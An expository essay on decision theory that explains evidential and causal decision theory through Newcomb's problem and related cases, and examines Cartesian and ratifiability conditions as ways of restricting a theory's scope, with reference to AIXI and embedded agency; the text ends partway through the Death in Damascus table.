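# Restricting the scope of decision theory: Cartesian and ratifiability conditions

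## What does it mean to restrict the scope of a decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Most decision theorists want a quite general theory. The guiding question of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), for example, is what criteria an agent's attitudes should satisfy "in any generic circumstances". Some theorists accept a less general theory. When a hard case poses a problem for their theory, they answer that it does not cover cases of that kind, and they try to state which kinds it does cover. Such a statement is a scope restriction, and the theory gives verdicts only within it.

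The Cartesian condition restricts a decision theory to agents who are separate from their environment and interact with it only through their observations and acts. The ratifiability condition restricts it to problems in which some option still looks at least as good as every alternative once the agent has decided on it.

### Expected utility, and two ways to calculate it

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma introduces the parts of a decision problem with the example of an agent deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The acts are the agent's options, which are to live on the boat or stay in her home town. The states are conditions outside her control that bear on the choice, such as whether the boat is seaworthy. An act and a state together produce an outcome, such as a year aboard with storm damage. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome.

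| | Boat seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Boat not seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of its state. For the boat this gives 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. The orthodox rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility, so Thoma's agent should go to sea.

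A person's preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities, although the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely. In an example from the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

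Moving onto a boat does not make it more seaworthy, but in some problems the act affects how likely each state is. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam and takes "I will pass" and "I will fail" as her states. If she will pass, not studying is worth 5 to her and studying is worth 1. If she will fail, not studying is worth −2 and studying is worth −8. Not studying is better in every state, which means that it dominates studying. Taking the dominant act is plainly bad advice here, however safe it sounds, because studying raises her chance of passing.

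One repair keeps the student's states and lets their probabilities vary with the act. Write P(S|A) for the probability of state S conditional on act A, and u(A,S) for the utility of doing A in S. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act at

V(A) = Σ_S P(S|A) u(A,S),

which measures how good the news would be that the agent does A. Say the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Then studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study.

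The other repair changes the states. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses hypotheses K about what the agent cannot affect, including how the results would depend on what she does, and values an act at

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) u(A,K).

Three hypotheses are enough for the student's case: she would pass either way, she would pass only if she studied, or she would fail either way. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 match the figures above. The expected utility of studying is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. These equal the earlier results because her choice gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

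The evidential repair widened the scope of decision theory. In the framework that Leonard Savage published in 1954, each column of the table has a single probability, whichever row the agent picks. As Schmidtz and Wright (2008) explain in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, this framework therefore allows only states whose probability does not depend on the act. The student could still use it, but only after redescribing her states. Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, the original version of EDT, dropped the requirement, and Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, counts this as an improvement on Savage. The usual view is that, other things equal, a theory that covers more cases is better, so anyone who wants to restore a limit needs to justify it.

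### Newcomb's problem

An act can also be evidence about something that it does not cause, and then the two formulas can disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. She knows that a predictor with an excellent record has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted she would take that box alone.

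| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let q be the predictor's accuracy, the same for either act, and let utility be proportional to money. By EDT,

V(one box) = 1,000,000q

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q.

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000(2q − 1) exceeds 1,000. This happens when q, the predictor's accuracy, exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

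Here q must be the probability of a correct prediction given what the agent does. Schmidtz and Wright mention Isaac Levi's warning that "right 90% of the time" could just as naturally describe the probability of the act given the prediction, and that neither figure follows from the other.

For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. She cannot affect that now, so the same p applies to both acts:

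U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever p is. CDT's calculation does not include the predictor's accuracy, q, so CDT favours taking both boxes even when the predictor is infallible.

According to the dominance argument, the million is either in the box or not, and in either case taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a variant in which a friend can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the friend sees, she will advise taking both, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always win a million, while people who take both nearly always win a thousand.

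Dominance reasoning misled the student, and here the dominance disappears if the columns are relabelled "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", so the argument needs a rule about which states count. In a 1969 essay, Nozick formulated and rejected the rule that dominance reasoning applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. This rule would exclude dominance reasoning from Newcomb's problem. It is a small scope restriction, since it limits one principle rather than a whole theory.

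Martin Gardner printed Nozick's reasons in his *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man knows that his father is either S, who died young of a hereditary disease, or T, who did not carry the gene for it. The gene also produces a tendency towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young himself. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to take up baseball for that reason, since nothing the man does now can change who his father is. He concluded that what matters is whether the acts influence the states. The example has a weakness, because the man's liking for academic life should give him evidence about whether he has the gene before he chooses. Still, most people will share Nozick's reaction, which is awkward for EDT.

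### Three responses to a hard case

A theorist whose theory gives an embarrassing answer has three ways to respond.

A decision theorist can change the rule when it gives the wrong answer. David Lewis did this in *Causal decision theory* (1981), where he argued that Newcomb's problem and similar cases show that the noncausal theory sometimes gives the wrong answer and therefore needs causal distinctions. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker had already suggested replacing the probability of a state conditional on an act with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act. He wanted to keep the theory general, and wrote that with the new reading the principle of expected utility could still be "universally applicable" (Stalnaker 1980).

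A decision theorist can also keep the rule and accept its verdict. Many causal decision theorists grant that two-boxers end up poorer and reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they may add that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Many people find this hard to accept, but the theory still gives the agent facing the boxes a recommendation.

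Or she can say that the theory never covered the case. Only this third response restricts the theory's scope, and it leaves the agent in front of the boxes without advice. Calling both acts permissible is different, because it means comparing them and finding nothing wrong with either, which someone who restricts the theory has not done.

A theorist can also exclude a case from decision theory without claiming that it is impossible. Gardner reports, through Nozick, that of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution to Newcomb's problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such predictor can exist. The last two groups had a possible reason for restricting decision theory, but a theorist who thinks Newcomb's problem could arise may still leave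 it out, much as a manual of chess openings leaves out endgames.

Schmidtz and Wright partly restrict the scope of decision theory. They think a person has to judge whether a decision theory applies before using it, and that this judgement depends mainly on causal structure. In their view, if the agent can influence the states, or cannot rule out that she does, she should calculate with conditional probabilities. If she knows that she has no influence and one act dominates, they think she should take the dominant act. They conclude that nobody has an all-purpose algorithm for decisions.

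The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal decision theory states the opposite ideal, that decision theory ought to address every possible decision problem, realistic or not. The article gives little argument for that ideal, but it also claims that many realistic cases share the structure of Newcomb's problem. These include medical conditions that cause both a symptom and a tempting habit, and prisoner's dilemmas between people who think alike. If such cases are common, a theorist cannot set Newcomb's problem aside merely by calling it science fiction.

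### World, beliefs and options

A restriction can fall on the world, on the agent's beliefs or on her options, and it matters a good deal which.

EDT and CDT can still disagree when decision theory is restricted to worlds without reliable predictors. Suppose a stage magician in such a world falsely persuades a player that he has predicted hundreds of earlier choices with 99% accuracy. Her decision is within the restricted scope because her world contains no reliable predictor. But EDT and CDT both calculate expected value from her beliefs, so EDT still recommends taking one box, with an expected payoff of $990,000 against $11,000 for taking both, and CDT still recommends taking both.

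The restriction could instead apply to beliefs. The theory would then cover only agents whose probabilities for the states are the same whichever act they suppose they will perform. This is act-state independence, one version of the Cartesian condition. It excludes the magician's victim but admits a player who faces a superb predictor and believes he is guessing at random. For her, q is 0.5, so EDT values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000, and the two theories agree.

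CDT's recommendation also depends on the player's beliefs about causes. Schmidtz and Wright suspect that the controversy persists largely because people do not quite believe the stipulation that their choice cannot affect the box. A very small doubt is enough for CDT to favour one box. Let r be the player's probability that her choice determines what is in the box. Taking one box gains her $999,000 if it does and costs her $1,000 if it does not. CDT therefore favours one box when 999,000r > 1,000(1 − r), which simplifies to r > 0.001. So the result that CDT favours both boxes at any q holds only for a player who is almost certain that she has no influence.

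Coin tosses illustrate restrictions on options. Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem includes a rule for players who leave the choice to chance: if the predictor foresees this, he puts nothing in the opaque box. The rule makes tossing a coin unprofitable, but it is still an option. A theorist could go further and restrict a theory to problems in which the agent has no random device, or to problems in which she has one. Suppose an agent loses a game whenever a predictor has correctly named her choice in advance. Against a perfect predictor, she is sure to lose if she must simply pick. If she may toss a fair coin whose result he cannot foresee, she has an even chance of winning. These are different decision problems, and a theory might cover only the second.

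However a theorist restricts the scope of a decision theory, she has to say which cases she excludes. They could be a handful of stories about predictors, or choices that people make every week. She also has to say whether there is a reason for excluding them that would convince someone who did not know which of them cause problems for her theory. If there is, she still has to say whether what she gains in the remaining cases, such as agreement between EDT and CDT, is worth having no answer in the excluded ones.

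## What does the Cartesian condition require?

A chess program receives a position and returns a move, and nothing else about the program affects the game. Writers on artificial intelligence call this kind of model dualistic or Cartesian, after René Descartes's separation of mind from body. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) define a model as dualistic if the agent influences its environment only through its actions and the environment has no other information about the agent. They think this assumption is accurate for chess, Go and video games, but often false of agents in the real world.

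The term "Cartesian condition" can mean at least four things, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest. In the examples, a policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation she may face.

| Claim | What it requires | A case that meets it but fails the claim in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | While the problem lasts, the agent affects the environment only by acting, and it affects her only through what she observes | Newcomb's problem with a predictor who studied the player beforehand |
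| Acts only | The environment responds to the acts the agent performs, and not to the policy or reasoning behind them | Two robots of the same design, each choosing a button in its own room |
| Act-state independence | The agent's probabilities for the states are the same whichever act she supposes she will perform | A commuter who is 70% sure she will take her umbrella |
| No self-prediction | The agent has no probabilities for her own acts | |

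The order is only rough, because hardly any of these claims implies another.

### What the environment responds to

*Acts only* is easiest to see in the notation of *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, a paper on learning agents. A policy π(y|z) gives the probability that the agent performs act y after history z. An environment μ(x|z,y) gives the probability that she then perceives x. Since μ depends on the history and the act but not on π, two agents who perform the same act after the same history face the same probabilities, however they came to perform it.

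This fails in Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) models such problems with "dependants", which are parts of the environment whose policy is a function of the agent's policy. If the function is the identity, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. Suppose the predictor runs such a copy once and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy takes one box. The player and the copy each independently take one box with probability x. The player's expected payoff then depends on their policy as well as their act. A player with x = 1 who takes one box is certain of $1,000,000, while a player with x = 0.5 who sees the same boxes and also takes one box can expect only $500,000.

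*Separate channels* still holds here on a loose reading, since nothing passes between the player and the predictor during the game except the boxes she sees and takes. Everitt and his co-authors use a stricter definition, under which the environment may have no other information about the agent, even from before the game. *Separate channels* then implies *acts only*, because an environment without information about the agent's policy cannot respond to it.

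An intermediate position can let the environment depend on the agent's policy but not on the reasoning behind it. In the essay *Coherent Care*, a decision problem may call the agent's decision procedure on several situations and use the answers, but it may not read the procedure's source code. This allows the predictor who runs a copy of the agent, but rules out a predictor who fills the box only for players who calculate with CDT, whatever they then choose.

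Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, normally assumes *acts only*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) contrasts this assumption with the "Newcomb-like decision processes" of Bell and colleagues (2021), in which rewards may depend directly on the policy.

*Acts only* can also hold where *separate channels* fails. In the toxoplasmosis problem, which Everitt and colleagues discuss, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. An agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. If she has the parasite, it influences her choice directly, without her observing anything, so *separate channels* fails. But the parasite does not respond to her policy or to anything she does with the kitten, so *acts only* holds.

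### What the agent believes

*Separate channels* and *acts only* are claims about the world, while act-state independence is a claim about beliefs. Either kind of claim can be true without the other, as in the cases of the stage magician's victim and the player who thinks a superb predictor is guessing.

Even when an agent's beliefs are accurate, her acts can be evidence about states they do not affect. The student with an exam can restore act-state independence by redescribing her states, but redescription does not work for the two robots in the table. Neither robot's choice affects the other's. If an engineer rewired one robot, the other would press the same button as before. Each robot's choice is still good evidence about the other's, because the same design produced both.

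An extra assumption about the agent's prior beliefs is needed, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write it down. Take an agent who is unsure which policy π she follows and which environment ν she is in. Her prior gives a weight w(π,ν) to every pair. Policy and environment are independent if

w(π,ν) = w(π) × w(ν).

For a robot with two buttons, equal and independent weights would give 0.25 to each combination of its button and the other robot's. If we suppose that it presses left, the other robot's probability of pressing left stays at 0.5. For robots of the same design, weights of 0.4 for each matching pair and 0.1 for each mismatched pair are more sensible. With these weights, supposing that the first robot presses left raises the other's probability of pressing left to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so act-state independence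 fails.

Act-state independence does not imply *no self-prediction*, because an agent can assume independence and still have probabilities for her own policies. For example, a commuter can be 70% sure she will take her umbrella without thinking that taking it is evidence of rain.

The reverse implication also fails. The student could be more confident of passing on the supposition that she studies than on the supposition that she does not, without any view of how likely she is to study. The usual definition of conditional probability, P(S|A) = P(S and A)/P(A), is unavailable to her because it requires a value for P(A), so she has to treat her probabilities on each supposition as basic. In the dualistic model of Everitt et al., likewise, each act a has its own distribution P_a over what follows, and there is no distribution over the acts. Some philosophers hold that nobody can deliberate about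 an act while assigning it a probability, but a modeller may also leave out act probabilities simply because the calculation does not need them.

### Savage's framework

Savage's framework builds in *no self-prediction* as well as act-state independence. It starts with a set of states, which are the objects of belief, and a set of consequences, which are the objects of desire. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. If the states are rain and no rain tomorrow, and the consequences are peace and nuclear war, there are four possible acts.

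| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Peace | Peace |
| f₂ | War | War |
| f₃ | War | Peace |
| f₄ | Peace | War |

With m states and n consequences, there are nᵐ acts. Herrmann (2023) points out in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* that just ten states and ten consequences give ten billion acts.

Savage then assumes that the agent has preferences over every one of these functions, an assumption called the rectangular field assumption. In any particular decision, she chooses from a short list of them. If her preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability measure on the states, and a utility function on the consequences that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she prefers a function f to a function g exactly when f has the higher expected utility.

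The strange acts help to derive the agent's probabilities from her preferences. Suppose f₃ brings war if it rains and peace if it is dry, while f₄ does the reverse. If she prefers peace to war and f₃ to f₄, she must think rain less likely than dry weather. If she is indifferent between f₃ and f₄, she must think the two equally likely. Comparisons over a finer division of the states turn these rankings into numerical probabilities.

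Herrmann's objection to the framework concerns an agent who thinks of herself as part of the natural world. He wants a model of such an agent to satisfy two requirements, richness and austerity. Richness requires the model to include all her reasoning and to give her the same kinds of attitudes towards propositions about herself as towards any others. Austerity requires it to include only what she thinks might be the case.

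Savage's framework is not rich enough because the agent has a probability for rain but none for "I will take my umbrella". Herrmann also notices that although the agent ranks all the acts in advance, the framework does not represent how she comes to believe that some of them are available. Someone who discovers that f₃ is available, for example, has learned something astonishing about weather and war, and ought to revise many of her other beliefs.

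The framework is not austere either, because the agent must rank f₃ even if she is certain that no act could make war depend on rain. Richard Jeffrey made this objection to similar gambles in Frank Ramsey's earlier theory. He thought that to treat such a gamble as real, the agent would have to change her views about the causes of war and weather so much as "to make nonsense of whatever judgment he might offer".

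A defender of Savage could reply that f₃ is only a measuring device, and that people can say which of two magical bargains they would take without believing in magic. They can, but it is then unclear whether their answers measure their actual beliefs about rain, which Savage needs, or the beliefs they would have if rain could start wars. The worry is much smaller when the consequences are sums of money, because a bookmaker can offer a bet that pays $10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. It grows as the consequences become more like whole ways the world might turn out.

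Jeffrey's own framework avoids f₃. It treats acts, states and consequences alike as propositions, and requires only that the agent can combine these with "not", "and" and "or". An agent who can think about rain and about war must be able to think about rain together with war, but she need not rank an act that makes one depend on the other. "I will take my umbrella" can have a probability like any other proposition. However, an agent's preferences determine her probabilities less precisely in this framework than in Savage's. Herrmann judges that Jeffrey's framework satisfies austerity and comes close to satisfying richness, but still lacks an account of how the agent identifies which propositions are her options.

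Herrmann's objections do not apply to every version of the Cartesian condition. An agent could have probabilities for her own acts, rank only the acts she thinks possible, and still be in an environment that responds only to what she does. A theorist can restrict decision theory to Cartesian agents without also requiring them to rank every function from states to consequences.

### AIXI and the physicalistic model

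The clearest example of a Cartesian agent is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It meets all four claims. At each step it outputs an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step k, when the last step is m:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^{−ℓ(q)}

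The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for a universal computer U and serves as a hypothesis about the environment. It takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^{−ℓ(q)}, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards. The rest of the formula uses these weights to calculate expected total reward, assuming AIXI will also choose the best action at every later step.

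AIXI's actions appear only as inputs to these programs, so AIXI has hypotheses about what follows from an action but none about what produces it. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game, who sees the screen, presses buttons and never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. None of AIXI's hypotheses can describe a world that contains an exact copy of AIXI, because every environment it considers is computable and AIXI is not.

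*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls an agent "decoupled" if its prior covers only environments, as AIXI's does, and "embedded" if its hypotheses describe agent and environment jointly. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent of the embedded kind, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts (observations paired with rewards). When joint AIXI considers an action, the hypotheses that predicted it gain weight, so the action is evidence about the environment. Joint AIXI therefore violates act-state independence and *no self-prediction*, and its reasoning resembles EDT. It still exchanges actions and percepts through fixed channels, so an agent can have beliefs about its own acts without being fully embedded.

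Everitt and colleagues set out a simpler contrast with AIXI, which they call the physicalistic model. The environment has a hidden state s, with information about the agent that she does not have. For a single decision with act a and percept e, her beliefs take the form

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a|s) × P(e|s, a).

The factor P(a|s) has no counterpart in AIXI, because it gives the probability of the agent's own act in each hidden state. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full or empty, each with probability 0.5. The player takes one box with probability 1 − ε if it is full and ε if it is empty, where ε is small. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box is also 1 − ε. Their model therefore requires the agent to assign probabilities to her own acts, and every act must have positive probability because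 she could not otherwise condition on performing it.

They do not think this makes the agent fully physicalistic. If she plays against her own source code, her opponent's move matches hers as a matter of logic, and a causal graph of hidden states, acts and percepts omits that connection.

### Is the boundary a fact?

All of this assumes that someone has already decided which part of the world is the agent. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a way to compare different ways of dividing the world into agent and environment. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of agent and environment options. It can be written as a matrix with a world in each cell.

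Suppose Ann and Ben will each go to the café or the park. There are four worlds: both go to the café (w₁), only Ann does (w₂), only Ben does (w₃), and both go to the park (w₄). With Ann as the agent, the frame is as follows.

| | Ben goes to the café | Ben goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the café | w₁ | w₂ |
| Ann goes to the park | w₃ | w₄ |

Swapping rows and columns makes Ben the agent and Ann part of his environment. Treating Ann and Ben as a single agent gives a frame with four rows and one column. If Ben can see where Ann is heading before he sets off, there is another 2-by-2 frame over the same worlds.

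| | Ann goes to the café | Ann goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| Ben follows Ann | w₁ | w₄ |
| Ben avoids Ann | w₂ | w₃ |

(Ben could also go to the café or the park regardless of Ann, which would add two more rows.) Mathematically, none of these frames is better than the others. But the last one describes Ben's options well only if he can see Ann, and whether he can is an ordinary fact about him. Likewise, treating Ann and Ben as one agent is misleading if they cannot coordinate.

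The choice of frame can determine what a decision theory recommends. The usual table for Newcomb's problem has two columns, one for each prediction. If the predictor is infallible, the player cannot take only the opaque box and find it empty, or take both boxes and find the million, so two of the table's four cells describe impossible worlds. If W may contain only possible worlds, the table must have a single column, in which taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. Taking both boxes dominates in the two-column table but is worse in the single-column one. Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar problem about two robots that run the same code. Each robot controls either its own action or the actions of both, depending on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

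Everitt and his co-authors show that CDT is also sensitive to how a modeller divides up the environment. In a numerical version of the toxoplasmosis problem, half of all people have the parasite, 80% of those who have it pet the kitten, and 20% of the others do. Petting has utility 1 and the symptoms have utility −10. If the parasite is in the hidden state, CDT gives it a probability of 0.5 whatever the agent does, so it values petting at 1 − 5 = −4 and refraining at −5. A second model removes the parasite from the hidden state and treats the symptoms as a chance outcome, with probability 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after refraining. The statistics linking acts to symptoms are the same, but CDT now values petting at 1 − 8 = −7 and refraining at −2, and recommends against petting. EDT gives −7 and −2 in both models.

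Everitt and his co-authors conclude that the modeller must decide what to put in the hidden state, and that finding a general principle for doing so is an open problem. Some choices are still better than others. In the second model, petting the kitten makes people ill, which is false in the story, and an experiment that randomly assigned people to pet kittens would reveal the mistake. A causal decision theorist therefore has good reason to reject that model, but the reason depends on causal facts that the original statistics do not determine.

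Physical facts also make some boundaries more natural than others. A skull or a cell membrane confines most influences to a few routes, but never all of them. For example, a computer warms the room as it calculates, regardless of its output. The separation is a matter of degree, and it can exist at several levels at once, as with a person inside a company.

The boundary, then, is partly up to the modeller, but once she has drawn it, it is a question of fact whether the environment responds only to the agent's acts. She can sometimes change whether it does by drawing the boundary elsewhere. If the agent in Newcomb's problem is the player standing in front of the boxes, the environment has already responded to her policy, so *acts only* fails. If the agent is the same player on the day before the prediction, and her act is to adopt a policy that she will then follow, the predictor responds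 only to that act, so *acts only* holds. But the theory is now being applied to a different decision, and the player in front of the boxes may no longer care which policy it would have been best to adopt the day before the prediction.

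## What does the ratifiability condition require?

In Newcomb's problem, someone who decides to take only the opaque box gains evidence that it contains the million, and therefore that she would get more by taking both boxes.

Richard Jeffrey tried to rule out such decisions in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* by requiring the agent's choice to be ratifiable. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's slogan: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

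### The causal form

Most later writers define ratifiability with causal expected utility. Let K range over hypotheses about what the agent cannot affect, as in CDT. Option A is ratifiable if, for every option B,

Σ_K P(K | decide A) u(A,K) ≥ Σ_K P(K | decide A) u(B,K).

Both sides use the probabilities the agent would have if she decided on A. *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper 1986) and *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) use probabilities conditional on the act instead of the decision. This makes no difference if the agent is certain to do what she decides.

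In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Once she has decided on | One box is worth | Both boxes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The ratifiability test compares the figures within an option's row. Taking one box fails because taking both would pay $1,000 more, and taking both boxes passes. EDT instead compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, so it recommends taking one box.

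Skyrms points out that ratifiability has no definition in Savage's framework, because that framework has no probabilities for states conditional on acts. Anyone who adds them has to say which propositions are acts and which are states outside the agent's influence, and this takes causal judgement.

If the agent's decisions give her no evidence about the states, P(K | decide A) equals P(K), and any option with the highest causal expected utility is ratifiable. So every problem that satisfies act-state independence and has finitely many options has a ratifiable option. The converse is false, because taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem although act-state independence fails there. The ratifiability condition is therefore less demanding than act-state independence for problems with finitely many options.

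### Jeffrey's evidential form

Jeffrey wanted to reach the causal theorist's verdicts without using causal concepts. He therefore separated deciding on an act from performing it, and allowed for a small chance that the agent decides on one act and performs another. In his version, A is ratifiable if, for every B,

Σ_K P(K | decide A, do A) u(A,K) ≥ Σ_K P(K | decide A, do B) u(B,K).

The right-hand side now includes whatever evidence the agent would get from doing B after deciding on A. Jeffrey's version works as he intended when the decision screens off the act from the state, which means that once she knows what she has decided, learning what she does gives her no further evidence about the state.

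Jeffrey's example was a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners think so much alike that each expects the other to do the same as he does. The utilities for one of them are:

| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

EDT recommends silence, because −1 is better than −4. Suppose the prisoner's decision is evidence of what the other will do, and his performance provides no further evidence. If he decides to confess, he expects the other to confess, so confessing is worth −4 and silence is worth −10. If he decides to stay silent, he expects the other to stay silent, so confessing is worth 0 and silence is worth −1. Only confessing is ratifiable, which is the answer Jeffrey wanted.

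Bas van Fraassen suggested the variant of the prisoner's dilemma that changed Jeffrey's mind. In it, whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other too. A prisoner who had decided to confess but found himself staying silent would therefore expect the other to be silent as well. Given a decision to confess, silence is worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey was still sure that the prisoner should confess. He had defended the evidential form in 1981, but by the time the new edition appeared he accepted that it gave the right answer in many of the troublesome cases but "alas! not all".

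Sobel doubts that the variant is realistic. A change of mind does not count as failing to carry out a decision, so the interference would have to be something like a stroke or a dose of a truth drug. It is hard to see why such an event would affect both prisoners or neither.

He prefers his own Popcorn Problem. A cinema-goer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. She believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal "POPCORN!!!" on the screen if and only if there is some left. She also believes that she will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences her. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there isn't. Staying put would be bad if there is popcorn and so-so if there isn't.

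If she decides to go, she will be nearly sure there is popcorn, and anything that might then stop her from reaching the lobby, such as a stroke, would be unrelated to popcorn. Going is therefore ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense. If she decides to stay but finds herself walking to the lobby anyway, the likely explanation is the signal, so her walking there would also be evidence of popcorn. Going therefore has the higher evidential value given a decision to stay, so staying is not ratifiable. Jeffrey's rule thus requires her to go, even though she is nearly sure there is no popcorn.

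The causal form handles both cases better. In van Fraassen's variant, confessing remains the only ratifiable option because it dominates silence. In the Popcorn Problem, going and staying are both ratifiable, because if the agent decided to stay, she would think the popcorn had sold out, and going would not change that. Ordinary CDT can then recommend staying because she now thinks popcorn is unlikely. But using the causal form means giving up Jeffrey's aim of doing without causal concepts.

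### A rule of choice or a limit on scope

A decision theorist can use ratifiability as a rule of choice, which forbids the agent from taking an unratifiable option. She can also use it as a scope condition, which limits her theory to problems with at least one ratifiable option but doesn't forbid any option.

Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a rule of choice. Harper defends it both as a rule of choice and as a restriction on the scope of decision theory. He tells the agent to choose an option with the highest causal expected utility among her ratifiable options. If she has none, he calls the problem "genuinely pathological" and is content for CDT to make no recommendation. In his view, an agent who commits to an unratifiable option gives herself evidence that the commitment is irrational.

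A theorist can accept either use without the other. *Lexical ratificationism* ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, but falls back on ordinary CDT when no option is ratifiable. It therefore includes the rule of choice but does not restrict the theory's scope. *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* (2014) treats it as a second attempt to save CDT, after an example by Andy Egan had refuted the stricter rule that only ratifiable options are rational. Conversely, a theorist could apply ordinary CDT to every problem that has a ratifiable option and give no verdict on the rest.

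One of Skyrms's results gives the scope condition some support. Suppose an agent is about to learn something, perhaps only by thinking further. She is certain that she will then choose an option with the highest expected utility, and she knows which option she would choose in response to each thing she might learn. Skyrms proves that the agent must already be certain of choosing an option that is ratifiable now.

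To see why, suppose she would choose A only if she learned e or learned e′. A is best given e and best given e′, so it is also best given that one of them is true. That is all she would learn from finding out that she will choose A. So A is best given that she chooses it, which makes it ratifiable.

So nobody facing a problem without a ratifiable option can have this kind of self-knowledge. A theory designed for agents who know they will follow it could reasonably leave such problems out. This gives the ratifiability condition only limited support, though, because people are seldom certain they will choose well, and they need advice when they are not.

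### Death in Damascus and the Psychopath Button

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example of an unstable problem in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that their appointment had always been there. Death makes his appointments weeks ahead from very reliable predictions. The man knows this, so wherever he decides to go, he has strong evidence that Death will be there.

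| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
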